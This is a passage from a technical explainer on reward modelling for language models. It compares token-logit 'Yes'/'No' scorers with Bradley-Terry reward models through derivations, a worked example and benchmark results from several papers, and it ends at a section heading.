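$L_{\text{verify}}$ is the cross-entropy on the "Yes" and "No" tokens. $L_{\text{correct}}$ is the ordinary next-token loss on correct solutions, which teaches the model to write them from the problem alone. The weight $\lambda$ was 1/4 for GSM8K and 1/3 for the simpler tasks. Training on both losses made the verifier more accurate on every task than training on verification alone ($\lambda=0$). Cobbe and colleagues had found the same with their reserved token, and suggested that a better understanding of how solutions are written helps a verifier tell them apart.

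In tests on GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues found that verification was best at intermediate values of $\lambda$ and got worse when $\lambda$ was raised too far. One possible reason is that a 150-token solution contributes 150 terms to the loss, while a verdict contributes one. Unless the software averages over tokens, even a modest $\lambda$ can let solution writing dominate the updates.

Sareen and colleagues moved the recipe into reinforcement learning. A policy that learns from checked answers produces large numbers of solutions already marked right or wrong, and they reused these as "Yes" and "No" examples for the same model. This requires no extra sampling and no second network. (In their formula $\lambda$ multiplies the verification term instead, so its values aren't comparable.)

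### Where the labels come from

The easiest labels to collect come from checking final answers. A program compares each solution's final answer with a reference, so 100 solutions to each of GSM8K's 7,500 training problems give 750,000 labels without any annotator reading a solution. Some of these labels are wrong, because a solution can reach the right number by faulty reasoning and the program can reject a right answer because of how it is written. In one example from Cobbe et al., the verifier gave a low score to a solution with bad reasoning and a correct final answer. That score counts as an error under these labels, although a teacher might well have scored the solution low too.

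The same labels can also be used to reward the model for stating a judgement that matches the label, as in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026). If the judgement is a single word and the reward is 1 or 0, the average gradient on $s$ has size $p(1-p)$, compared with $|p-y|$ for cross-entropy. For the bad reply in the toy example, where $p=0.88$, the gradient is about 0.10 instead of 0.88. Confident mistakes therefore produce much weaker corrections, unless the algorithm rescales the rewards.

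Where no program can check the answer, people can mark single replies as good or bad. Search models have already been trained on labels like these at large scale. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) notes that MS MARCO, the collection used to train monoT5, has only binary relevance labels. When people disagree about a reply, cross-entropy training moves the predicted probability of "good" towards the share who approve. If seven of ten raters mark the reply as good, the loss is lowest at $p=0.7$, a log-odds score of 0.85. This averaging works less well when strict and lenient raters see different kinds of prompt, because the model may learn that replies to some kinds are bad when only the raters differed.

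Many existing datasets contain preference pairs instead. Razin and colleagues write the loss for one pair as

$$-\log P(\text{Yes}\mid\text{preferred reply})-\log P(\text{No}\mid\text{rejected reply})$$

Each pair becomes two separate examples, one for each reply, so the data are automatically balanced. But a good reply that lost to a better one gets the label "No".

Labels can also come from written feedback. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA turn people's comments into yes-or-no labels on named criteria, so one reply may be a "Yes" example for clarity and a "No" example for accuracy. Both examples use the same loss function.

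## How does it differ from a Bradley-Terry reward model?

A Bradley-Terry reward model learns directly from preference pairs, so a developer doesn't have to turn them into separate "Yes" and "No" examples. Its loss depends only on the difference between the two replies' scores. This loss, more than the scalar head, makes the two kinds of model mathematically different. A developer could also apply it to log-odds scores, or train a scalar head on good-or-bad labels.

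### The Bradley-Terry loss

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952, and people have long used such models to rank sports teams from match results. It gives each competitor a strength and predicts who will win. For two replies to the same prompt, with scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

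The loss for one pair is the negative log of the probability that the model gives to the rater's actual choice. With $r_c$ for the chosen reply and $r_r$ for the rejected one, it is

$$L_{\text{BT}}=-\log\sigma(r_c-r_r)$$

If the chosen reply scores 3 and the rejected one 1, the model gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. Scores of 103 and 101 give the same loss, and so do −5 and −7, because a constant $c$ added to both scores cancels:

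$$(r_c+c)-(r_r+c)=r_c-r_r$$

Raters normally compare replies to the same prompt, so the constant added to the scores can be different for every prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the zero level of a Bradley-Terry reward model is arbitrary for each prompt. The loss can train the model to score one reply above another, but not to measure whether either is good.

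If $p$ is the predicted probability of the rater's choice, the derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss is $-(1-p)$ with respect to the chosen reply's score and $+(1-p)$ with respect to the rejected reply's score. These are equal and opposite, so the loss never pushes both scores up or down together. For a linear scalar head, the gradient on the weights is proportional to the difference between the two replies' hidden states, so anything the states have in common, such as a representation of the prompt's topic, cancels.

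In a real network, these constants aren't random. If the network learns that replies with arithmetic slips lose comparisons, it will probably give such replies lower scores on every prompt, so the scores will carry some information about absolute quality. But this is a by-product of how the network generalises, and the loss doesn't correct cases where it fails.

### What a score of zero means

Cross-entropy on good-or-bad labels depends on each score separately. If the first reply is good and the second is bad, their combined loss is $-\log\sigma(s_1)-\log\sigma(-s_2)$. This is 0.63 for scores of 1 and −1, 1.36 for scores of 3 and 1, and about 101 for scores of 103 and 101. The gap between the two scores is 2 in each case, but the loss is far higher when the bad reply has a large positive score.

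Because this training moves $\sigma(s)$ towards the share of similar replies that the labels mark as good, a score of 0 means that a reply is as likely to be good as bad, and a score of 2 means a probability of 0.88. (Whether trained models actually reach these values is a matter of calibration, which a later section covers.)

Balancing the training data shifts this zero, but the developer can correct for it. If 20% of a policy's replies are good and the developer discards bad ones until half of those left are good, subtracting log 4, or about 1.39, from every score restores the original meaning. If the developer instead balances the data separately for each prompt, each prompt needs its own correction, and the scores lose much of the information about which prompts usually get good replies.

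### Deriving one from the other

The log-odds score and the Bradley-Terry score are closely related. Suppose each of two replies is good or bad independently of the other, with probabilities $p_1=\sigma(s_1)$ and $p_2=\sigma(s_2)$. The chance that only the first is good is $p_1(1-p_2)$, and the chance that only the second is good is $(1-p_1)p_2$. If someone reveals that exactly one of them is good, the chance that it is the first is

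$$\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)p_2}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$ turns each probability into odds, and the odds $p/(1-p)$ are equal to $e^{s}$:

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}}=\sigma(s_1-s_2)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with log-odds scores in place of $r_1$ and $r_2$. A developer can therefore use a token-logit reward model to predict comparisons by subtracting one reply's log-odds score from the other's. A Bradley-Terry score can't be converted into log-odds, because it leaves out the constant needed for the conversion.

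The same algebra shows what Bradley-Terry training discards. Let $Q=p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)p_2$, the chance that exactly one of the two replies is good. The loss for labelling the first reply "Yes" and the second "No" splits into two terms:

$$-\log\sigma(s_1)-\log\sigma(-s_2)=-\log\sigma(s_1-s_2)-\log Q$$

The first term on the right is the Bradley-Terry loss. The second depends on the absolute level of the scores. With scores of 3 and 1, the first term is 0.13 and the second is 1.23, for a total of 1.36. For a fixed difference between the scores, $Q$ is highest when they are equally far above and below zero, so the second term pulls their midpoint towards zero. This is appropriate if one reply is good and the other is bad, but not if the labels only record which reply won.

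The derivation assumes that a rater compares one good reply with one bad one, so it doesn't explain how raters choose between two good replies. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives a derivation that covers this case. Each reply has a fixed value, each rater adds a personal bias to it, and the rater picks the reply with the higher sum. The Bradley-Terry formula follows if the difference between the two biases has a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution. The scores then measure value relative to how much raters differ, and need not be log-odds.

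### Two strong replies and two weak ones

Suppose an easy prompt asks for the capital of Australia. Replies A and B both say Canberra, but A is a little clearer. A hard prompt asks why a large program crashes and gives only a short error log. Replies C and D are mostly guesses, but C is a little closer to the cause. Suppose also that the true log-odds of being good are 4 for A, 3 for B, −2 for C and −3 for D, and that raters' comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry formula with these values. Raters then prefer A to B in 73% of comparisons, since $\sigma(1)=0.73$, and prefer C to D equally often.

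With plenty of data, three ways of training would give these scores:

| Reply | Chance of being good | Trained on good-or-bad labels | Trained with the Bradley-Terry loss | Trained on pairs split into "good" and "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (easy prompt) | 98% | 4 | $c_1+1$ | 1 |
| B (easy prompt) | 95% | 3 | $c_1$ | −1 |
| C (hard prompt) | 12% | −2 | $c_2+1$ | 1 |
| D (hard prompt) | 5% | −3 | $c_2$ | −1 |

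Bradley-Terry training learns both differences correctly but doesn't determine the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. They could be 3 and −3, which would reproduce the true values, or 0 and 5. With 0 and 5, a cutoff of 3 would accept both guesses about the crash and reject both correct answers about Australia.

The last column shows what happens when the developer labels the winner of each comparison "good" and the loser "bad". B loses 73% of its comparisons, so 73% of its labels are "bad" and its score settles at −1, although it has a 95% chance of being good. C wins 73% of its comparisons and settles at 1, although it is almost certainly bad. A cutoff at zero would keep C and discard B. The order within each prompt is still correct, so best-of-N would pick the same replies as before. (The gap within each pair has doubled from 1 to 2, which could matter in reinforcement learning.)

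Splitting the pairs therefore gives the model a zero point, but the wrong one. The score measures how often a reply beats the other replies to its prompt, so "Yes" no longer means that the reply is good.

### Why comparisons are popular

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives simplicity as one reason pairwise comparisons remain common. A rater who compares two replies doesn't need a standard for what counts as good. A strict rater and a lenient one may agree about which of two essays is better even if they disagree about whether an essay passes. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes absolute scores from a model as unreliable, and partly for that reason uses the Bradley-Terry loss to train a model that scores reasoning.

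Comparing two replies to the same prompt also cancels out the prompt's difficulty. Suppose a developer collects equal numbers of good-or-bad labels for replies like A, B, C and D. A scorer that gives every reply even odds has an average loss of 0.69. Distinguishing easy prompts from hard ones lowers the loss to 0.215, even if the scorer can't tell A from B or C from D. Learning to tell those replies apart as well lowers it only to 0.209. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, distinguishing easy prompts from hard ones doesn't lower the loss at all, while learning which reply is better lowers it from 0.69 to 0.58.

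The example is extreme because the two prompts are far apart. When a prompt has both clearly good and clearly bad replies, training on good-or-bad labels also rewards the model for telling them apart. Zhang and colleagues cap the number of correct and incorrect solutions per problem, which makes difficulty less useful as a shortcut but has the drawback for the zero point described above.

However, as *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out, a comparison label doesn't record which qualities decided the preference or how much each counted. The rater may have preferred one reply for its clarity, length or confident tone, and the model has to infer the reason from many other pairs.

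### What absolute labels make possible

A meaningful zero lets a developer set a threshold. A data-filtering program can keep only replies that score above 2, and a chatbot can decline to answer when none of its candidate replies scores above 0. A Bradley-Terry model would return the best of those candidates without indicating that all of them were bad.

The literature disagrees on whether Bradley-Terry scores can be compared with a fixed threshold. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) trains its image scorer on comparisons and describes its scores as absolute assessments suitable for thresholding and filtering. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) argues that such scores reflect only relative preference, which makes it hard to establish a trusted acceptance threshold. The second view follows from the loss, because training on comparisons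 doesn't fix the overall level of the scores, even if the scorer can rate a single image. A developer can still choose a cutoff by checking scores against images of known quality, but the cutoff works only as far as score levels happen to agree across prompts, which the developer would have to test.

The difference also matters when comparing replies to different prompts, as when a company ranks its chatbot's answers to thousands of questions to find those that most need attention. Log-odds scores are at least trained to have the same meaning for every question.

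Good-or-bad labels also suit feedback on a single reply. A user who presses a thumbs-down button has usually seen only one answer, and a test suite passes or fails one piece of code at a time. A Bradley-Terry loss can use such data only if the developer also has a reply to the same prompt with the opposite label. If every reply to a prompt passed, or every reply failed, the developer has labels but cannot form a pair.

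Finally, a developer can change a yes-or-no scorer's criterion by editing the template. A Bradley-Terry model could also allow this if raters compared replies on a named criterion, such as clarity, and the model received that criterion as part of its input. But the usual preference data records only an overall choice, so a model trained on it has no examples of how a different criterion would change the result.

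Both models give each reply a single score that doesn't depend on the reply it's compared with, so neither can represent cyclic preferences. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce all three preferences. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that any Bradley-Terry reward model does no better than random guessing on such cycles. A pairwise judge could represent them, because it compares the two replies directly.

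These arguments are hard to test by experiment because the two approaches need different data. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) found a lack of evidence that either Bradley-Terry training or training on ratings was better when the data matched, mainly because existing datasets contained only one of the two formats. Developers can also combine the two approaches. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains one model on both comparisons and ratings of several qualities, and reports that the comparisons improve the model's ratings and the ratings make its overall score harder to exploit.

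### Is the right order enough?

In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, the conference version of their 2024 paper, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) ask whether reward models need the Bradley-Terry formula. They contrast its use in ranking chatbots with its use in reward modelling. In a public chatbot arena, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 for each model, which is enough for the formula to estimate each chatbot's strength directly. In reward modelling, a reply typically appears in only one comparison, which is far too few to estimate its score separately. The reward model therefore has to predict scores from features of the text, as a sports analyst might rate a new team from its players and budget.

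Sun and his co-authors prove that, under certain smoothness assumptions, a neural network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on enough comparisons approaches the true reward, up to an additive constant. The guarantee is for pairs like those in the training data, so if raters only compare replies to the same prompt, it seems the constant can differ between prompts.

They then argue that the formula is sufficient but not necessary. Picking the best reply only requires scores in the right order, a property they call order consistency, so any increasing transformation of the true reward would work. Order consistency is enough for best-of-N, but not for averaging over several criteria or for most reinforcement learning.

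An alternative to the Bradley-Terry model is to split each pair into a winner and a loser and train an ordinary classifier on the two labels. If the classifier labels both replies correctly, it also ranks them correctly, so every misordered pair contains at least one labelling error. The classifier's logit is used as the reward, and it estimates how likely a reply is to beat a typical opponent rather than how likely it is to be good.

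Sun and colleagues compared the two methods in more than 12,000 runs. They took replies from six language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without extra fine-tuning) to prompts from two Anthropic datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness. Existing reward models, with random errors added, stood in for human raters. The new Bradley-Terry models were small networks, and the new classifiers were either small networks or decision trees. Both took as input an embedding, a fixed list of numbers that represents the prompt and reply. Each new model then chose the best of 500 replies, and the simulated rater's own score measured the quality of that choice.

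The classifiers generally chose better replies than the Bradley-Terry models, and their performance fell less as the share of wrong labels rose from 5% to 38%. The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. The simulated raters made errors exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, which human raters may not do, so the experiment gave the Bradley-Terry models ideal conditions in that respect.

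However, the test also did not expose a weakness of the classifiers. Choosing among 500 replies to one prompt depends only on the order within that prompt, so the mislabelling of strong losers and weak winners across prompts did not hurt their results. None of the models used the logit of a word such as "Yes" either. The experiments support splitting pairs as a way to rank replies, but they don't show that the resulting score has a useful zero point or that a token-logit reward model would gain as much.

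Another set of runs compared replies to different prompts. Two replies from the same model to the same prompt are often about equally good, so raters make more mistakes. Pairing replies at random across prompts gives larger differences in quality, and this improved both kinds of reward model. The gain was largest when same-prompt replies were similar, and shrank when the same-prompt pairs consisted of the best and worst of ten replies.

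Comparing replies to different prompts also makes scores comparable across prompts. If A, B, C and D are each compared with the other three equally often, Bradley-Terry training determines every difference between their scores, leaving only a constant that can be added to all four. A classifier trained on winners and losers would learn scores of about 2.3, 1.1, −1.1 and −2.3, which are in the right order. Zero would still mean winning half of all comparisons, so it would be too strict a cutoff for a good reply if most replies in the data were good. It is also unclear how well people could make these comparisons. A reward model can score any two replies, but a person would have to decide whether a correct capital city is better than a partly correct explanation of a crash.

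### A distribution over grades

The ordinal probabilistic reward model that *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* introduces combines token probabilities with training on pairs. A language model reads one reply and a grading instruction. The program takes the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "9" and rescales them to add up to 1. During training it does this separately for the chosen and rejected replies, and then computes the chance that a grade drawn for the chosen reply is higher than one drawn for the rejected reply:

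$$P(\text{chosen}\succ\text{rejected})=\sum_{i>j}P_c(i)\,P_r(j)$$

The loss is the negative log of the probability that the chosen reply gets a higher grade than the rejected one. Suppose the chosen reply has a 0.5 probability of grade 6 and 0.5 of grade 7, while the rejected reply has a 0.4 probability of grade 5 and 0.6 of grade 6. A 7 always wins and a 6 wins only against a 5, so the probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. The grades tie in the remaining 30% of cases, which count as failures in the loss. After training, each reply's score is its expected grade, which is 6.5 for the chosen reply and 5.6 for the rejected one.

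Bradley-Terry is a special case of this idea in which grades are continuous and each reply's grade follows a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) of the same shape. Only the curve's position differs between replies, and that position serves as the Bradley-Terry score. The nine-grade version allows other shapes. For a joke that half the raters love and half dislike, the model can put probability on both 2 and 8, whereas a Bradley-Terry model can only raise or lower a single score. Replacing the new loss with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same 32-billion-parameter model reduced accuracy by 1.1% to 2.1%, depending on the benchmark.

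Reading a score from digit tokens doesn't by itself determine the score's absolute level. In the example above, lowering every grade by 3 leaves the probability at 0.7. The ends of the scale limit such shifts, and pretraining probably gives the model some tendency to use 9 for good replies and 2 for poor ones. In a test on 100 good and 100 bad replies picked by experts, the model, trained only on pairs, generally graded the good ones above 5 and the bad ones below 5.

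The paper fixes the level more firmly by labelling each reply in a pair as good, normal or bad. Good replies should get grades from 7 to 9, normal ones from 4 to 6 and bad ones from 1 to 3. In the basic version, the loss counts only the probability within the right ranges. If the chosen reply in the example is good and the rejected one is normal, this probability is 0.5, since 7 is the only one of the chosen reply's grades that counts as good. Shifting the grades down by 3 would make the probability 0 and the loss infinite. The final version widens the permitted region because the basic loss did not push grades further apart once they were in the right ranges.

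Both replies in a pair, A and B, can also be labeled "good". The model then learns that A is better than B without learning that B is bad, which avoids the error caused by splitting the pair. With these labels, the model graded most of the experts' good replies from 7 to 9 and most of the bad ones from 1 to 3.

The extra labels helped less consistently on benchmarks, raising accuracy on one group of tests at every model size but often lowering it on others. The paper attributes the drops to noise in the labels, which came mostly from an AI system. More careful human labels gave better results in a role-playing domain, where training on 31,000 labelled examples gave an average score of 65.4 over four measures, compared with 63.5 for a Bradley-Terry model. Adding an equal number of ordinary preference pairs without quality labels raised the scores to 70.2 and 66.3 respectively. A developer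 may therefore be able to collect cheap comparisons for most of the data and use a smaller set of absolute labels to set the level of the scores.

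## Which kind of reward model ranks replies more accurately?

Researchers usually test a reward model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, where human raters or an answer key determine which reply is better. The model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the better reply the higher score, and random guessing scores about 50%. Accuracy depends only on the order within each pair, so it makes no difference that a score of zero is meaningful for a token-logit model but arbitrary for a Bradley-Terry model.

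### Against a pairwise judge

In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) compared a token-logit scorer with a pairwise judge on summaries of Reddit posts. They used 64,000 human choices between two summaries of the same post, and trained two copies of T5-XXL, a language model with 11 billion parameters. The scorer took a post and one summary as input and learned to answer "Good" for summaries raters preferred and "Bad" for those they rejected. Its score was the probability of "Good". The judge took the post and both summaries as input and learned to answer "A" or "B". On choices held back from training, the scorer matched the raters' choices 71.34% of the time and the judge 73.23%.

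Zhao and colleagues had expected the judge to do better because the raters had also compared summaries side by side. The labels may also have lowered the scorer's accuracy, since splitting each pair gives "Bad" to a good summary that lost to a better one. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. Both accuracies were similar to that of an older 6-billion-parameter reward model from the project that collected the data. That model had a scalar head and a Bradley-Terry loss, but it also differed in size and architecture, so the comparison is rough.

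The judge's small lead seems to have carried over to summarisers trained with it. A T5 model with 770 million parameters wrote eight summaries of each post. The scorer or the judge then picked better and worse summaries, and training made the better ones more probable relative to the worse. The trained model's summaries beat human-written ones in 82% to 84% of comparisons when the scorer picked the pairs, and in about 86% when the judge did. But the same judge decided these comparisons, which probably favoured the summariser trained on its choices.

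Zhao and colleagues also asked human raters to compare each new summariser with an older 6-billion-parameter one trained with reinforcement learning. The summariser trained with the judge won 66% of these comparisons. The one trained with the scorer won 56%, which wasn't a statistically significant lead. The raters didn't compare the two new summarisers with each other.

A pairwise judge's accuracy also depends on how a benchmark treats the order of the replies. JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one reply is correct and the other isn't, counts a pairwise judge as right only if it picks the correct reply in both orders. Wang and colleagues tested RewardAnything-8B, a model that reads the replies together and reasons in writing. It picked the correct reply in 77.1% of pairs when that reply came first, in 65.1% when it came second, and in both orders in 62.6%. A model that scores one reply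 at a time can't make errors that depend on the order of the replies.

### Against a classifier with its own answer token

Zhang and colleagues tested the one-token version of their generative verifier on maths and two simpler tasks. It performed about as well as, or slightly better than, a classifier trained on correct and incorrect solutions. That classifier also reads a token's logit, so the experiment mainly tested the effect of adding a written question and using an ordinary word as the answer. It didn't include a Bradley-Terry model. They also trained the verifier to write correct solutions, which may account for some of its small advantage.

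### Turning written feedback into yes-or-no labels

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA made the most direct comparison with a Bradley-Terry model. They started with HelpSteer3-Feedback, a dataset of 40,821 prompts with two replies each. Each reply has comments of 50 to 250 words from up to three annotators. The prompts cover general questions, science, programming and several languages.

DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, read each comment and listed the criteria the annotator mentioned. For each criterion, it had to quote the relevant words from the comment and mark whether the reply met the criterion (yes, no or partially). For example, if an annotator says that a reply fixes a bug but that the code needs inline comments, the second remark becomes the criterion "includes inline comments" with the label "no".

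Wang and colleagues then filtered the criteria. They had noticed that the model tended to invent criteria when it didn't have to cite evidence, so they dropped the 2.2% whose citation didn't match the comment. They also removed "helpfulness", because it is an overall verdict, and "partially", because annotators mean different things by it. The strictest filter kept a criterion only if every other annotator of that reply had mentioned a similar one. They measured similarity with an embedding model so that "correctness" could match "accuracy".

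The filters cut 1.2 million extracted labels to about 100,000. About 33,000 remain if matching labels from the three annotators count only once, and these cover 1,414 different criteria. More than half of the labels have one-word criteria such as "clarity".

To check the extraction, three volunteers each read 126 randomly chosen comments with their extracted labels. The majority agreed with the label in 88.9% of cases, though the volunteers agreed with one another only moderately. About one label in nine may therefore not match what the annotator wrote.

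Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for one pass through these labels. The model learned to answer "Yes" or "No" when given a conversation and a criterion, and its score was the log-odds. They trained their Bradley-Terry model on the same prompts and replies, but with labels showing which reply the annotators preferred overall.

### Results on hard and easy pairs

The main test was RM-Bench, which has 1,327 prompts in chat, maths, code and safety. Each prompt has a right and a wrong reply, both written in several styles, from short and plain to long and formatted. A pair is easy if the right reply has the more elaborate style, normal if the styles match, and hard if the wrong reply has the more elaborate style.

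| Model | RM-Bench overall | Easy | Normal | Hard | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, 70B | 78.5 | 89.2 | 82.0 | 64.2 | 68.9 |
| Token logit, 70B, a criterion for each test category | 83.6 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 80.5 | 76.3 |
| Same model, "accuracy of information" for every test | 81.9 | 85.3 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 70.9 |
| Token logit, 70B, trained only on "helpfulness" | 79.9 | 85.3 | 82.3 | 72.2 | 71.4 |
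| Token logit, 70B, equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" | 81.5 | 83.5 | 83.0 | 78.1 | 76.3 |
| Bradley-Terry, 8B | 71.4 | 82.9 | 73.9 | 56.6 | 62.9 |
| Token logit, 8B, a criterion for each test category | 72.5 | 80.2 | 73.7 | 63.7 | 64.0 |

The token-logit model is 5.1 points more accurate than the Bradley-Terry model on RM-Bench overall, but less accurate on easy pairs. Its 16.3-point lead on hard pairs adds 5.4 points to the overall average, more than its entire overall lead. The Bradley-Terry model probably learned to score longer, better formatted replies higher because they tend to win comparisons. This helps on easy pairs, where the right reply also looks better, and hurts on hard ones. The token-logit model is asked about accuracy, which should make it less likely to reward formatting.

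The lead also varies by subject. On chat prompts, the token-logit model scored 85.3 and the Bradley-Terry model 73.6. On maths, the Bradley-Terry model was slightly ahead on RM-Bench (82.7 to 81.9), and the two tied on JudgeBench. Raters probably prefer the correct one of two maths solutions in most cases, so a correctness criterion adds little information beyond the preference labels.

RM-Bench gives its four subjects equal weight, although one of them, chat, has only 129 prompts. More than half of the 5.1-point lead comes from those 129 prompts. If every prompt counted equally, the lead would be about 3.4 points.

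The gap is larger on JudgeBench, at 7.4 points, but with 350 pairs that is a difference of 26 correct answers. In the coding category, the lead of almost ten points is a difference of four pairs.

Wang and colleagues also built PrincipleBench, a benchmark of 487 pairs in which one reply meets a stated criterion and the other doesn't. They kept only pairs whose labels three human annotators agreed on. The scores were close, at 91.6 for the token-logit model and 89.5 for the Bradley-Terry model, even though the Bradley-Terry model wasn't given the criterion. It scored higher than the token-logit model on factual accuracy (91.5 to 89.4) and lower on avoiding repetition (89.7 to 100). Perhaps a reply that fails one criterion is usually worse overall, so a general preference model can pick the right reply without being given the criterion.

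### How much of the lead comes from the criteria?

The two 70B models were trained on the same text, but one learned only which reply the annotators preferred, while the other learned what they had praised and criticised. This difference could explain much of the lead, even if reading a score from the "Yes" and "No" logits has no advantage of its own.

The token-logit model trained only on "helpfulness" allows a closer comparison with the Bradley-Terry model, because both learned from overall verdicts rather than separate criteria. Its label was "Yes" if all three annotators had rated a reply perfectly or mostly helpful, and "No" if all three had rated it slightly or not helpful. It beat the Bradley-Terry model by only 1.4 points on RM-Bench and 2.5 on JudgeBench, while the model trained on many criteria beat it by 5.1 and 7.4.

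The logit-based model's advantage is more striking on hard pairs, where it scores 72.2 compared with 64.2 for the Bradley-Terry model. Judging each reply separately may reduce the influence of style, even without a specific criterion. The number and selection of training examples could also have contributed, because a reply with mixed ratings gets no "helpfulness" label but can still appear in a preference pair.

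Another problem is that Wang and colleagues chose the criterion for each test category. Most choices are easy to understand, such as "correctness of answer" for maths and "accuracy of facts" for chat. But they used "ethical compliance" for the reasoning questions in JudgeBench without explaining why. If they picked it after trying several criteria on the test questions, the score would overstate how well the model does on new questions.

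The fixed-criterion test suggests that these choices matter a good deal on JudgeBench. When "accuracy of information" was the criterion for every category, the same model's score fell from 76.3 to 70.9, only 2.0 points above Bradley-Terry. Its reasoning score fell from 74.5 to 69.4, the same as Bradley-Terry's. On RM-Bench, its overall score fell less and stayed 3.4 points above Bradley-Terry, and its score on hard pairs barely changed.

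A developer who knows what kind of question a user has asked could reasonably use a different criterion for each kind. To measure that benefit fairly, researchers would need to fix the criteria before seeing any test results.

In the same test, the model trained on many criteria but tested with only one scored 2.0 points higher on RM-Bench than the model trained only on "helpfulness", and 0.5 points lower on JudgeBench. Training on many criteria therefore seems to do no serious harm to a model that will later be used with only one.

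The size of the token-logit model's lead also depends on the baseline. Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, an existing NVIDIA reward model, scored 79.9 on RM-Bench and 73.7 on JudgeBench, higher than the Bradley-Terry model that Wang and colleagues trained for the comparison. The token-logit model leads this stronger baseline by 3.7 points on RM-Bench and 2.6 on JudgeBench. The NVIDIA model has the same weakness on hard pairs, where it scored 63.5.

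### Balanced labels and smaller models

Before the agreement filter, 64.6% of the labels were "Yes". To test whether this imbalance mattered, Wang and colleagues randomly removed labels until every criterion had equal numbers of "Yes" and "No". Accuracy fell from 83.6 to 81.5 on RM-Bench and stayed at 76.3 on JudgeBench. The balanced set had about 16,000 labels, slightly under half of the original, so the drop may come from having less data. The test gives no evidence that a moderate excess of "Yes" labels makes the ranking less accurate.

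More data didn't always help either. When Wang and colleagues loosened the agreement filter, the number of labels rose from 33,000 to 95,000, but accuracy fell to 82.8 on RM-Bench and 72.3 on JudgeBench. The extra labels were presumably noisier, because annotators' criteria didn't have to match as closely. A stricter filter left 11,000 labels and gave accuracies of 81.9 and 73.7.

With an 8B base model, the token-logit scorer led by only 1.1 points on each benchmark, which is four pairs on JudgeBench. It was 7.1 points better on hard pairs and 2.7 points worse on easy ones, a similar but weaker pattern than at 70B. A larger model may be better at applying an unfamiliar criterion, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

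### Reworded replies and new subjects

Benchmark scores can hide how a reward model copes with text unlike its training data. Razin and colleagues tested this with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, comparing scalar heads and P(Yes) scorers with a reward computed from the reply's own likelihood:

$$r=\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(\text{reply}\mid\text{prompt})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{reply}\mid\text{prompt})}$$

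Here $\pi$ is the probability of the reply under the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under the original model, and $\beta$ is a constant. The reward is high if training has made the reply more probable. This formula comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

Unlike P(Yes), which depends on one answer token, the likelihood reward combines the probabilities of all the tokens in the reply itself.

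Razin and colleagues trained the models on 2,000 pairs of chat replies or 1,000 pairs of maths solutions, and tested them on sets of 200 pairs. To test the effect of rewording, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the chat replies or translate them into French and Spanish. The figures below are percentages averaged over the six language models. Where a row covers several test sets, its figures are also averaged over those sets.

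| Trained on | Tested on | Scalar head | P(Yes) | Reply's own likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat pairs | 75.2 | 71.4 | 64.6 |
| Chat | The same pairs, reworded or translated | 66.5 | 66.6 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1 | 61.6 | 72.0 |
| Maths | New maths pairs from the same source | 97.1 | 97.9 | 97.2 |
| Maths | Maths pairs from another benchmark | 98.8 | 91.8 | 51.5 |
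| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5 | 56.3 | 51.7 |

Neither the scalar head nor P(Yes) was more accurate on every test. The scalar head was 3.8 points better on new chat pairs, but rewording removed this lead. It was also 7 points better on maths from another benchmark. P(Yes) was 5.8 points better when models trained on maths judged chat and code, but this has limited practical value because its accuracy was 56.3%, not far above guessing.

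The scalar head was trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, while the P(Yes) scorer was trained on pairs split into separate examples labelled "Yes" or "No". Any difference in accuracy could therefore come from the loss, from where the model produces the score, or from both. The split labels suit maths better than chat because a rejected maths solution is actually wrong, and P(Yes) did as well as the scalar head on new maths pairs from the same source. However, this doesn't explain why P(Yes) did worse than the scalar head on maths from the other benchmark.

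Razin and colleagues also measured how far apart each model scored the two replies in a pair, relative to the overall spread of its scores. After maths training, the average gap on chat and code was 0.76 for the scalar head and 0.25 for P(Yes). Part of the shortfall for P(Yes) may come from using a probability as the score, which compresses differences near 0 and 1.

### Why a reply's own likelihood is a fragile reward

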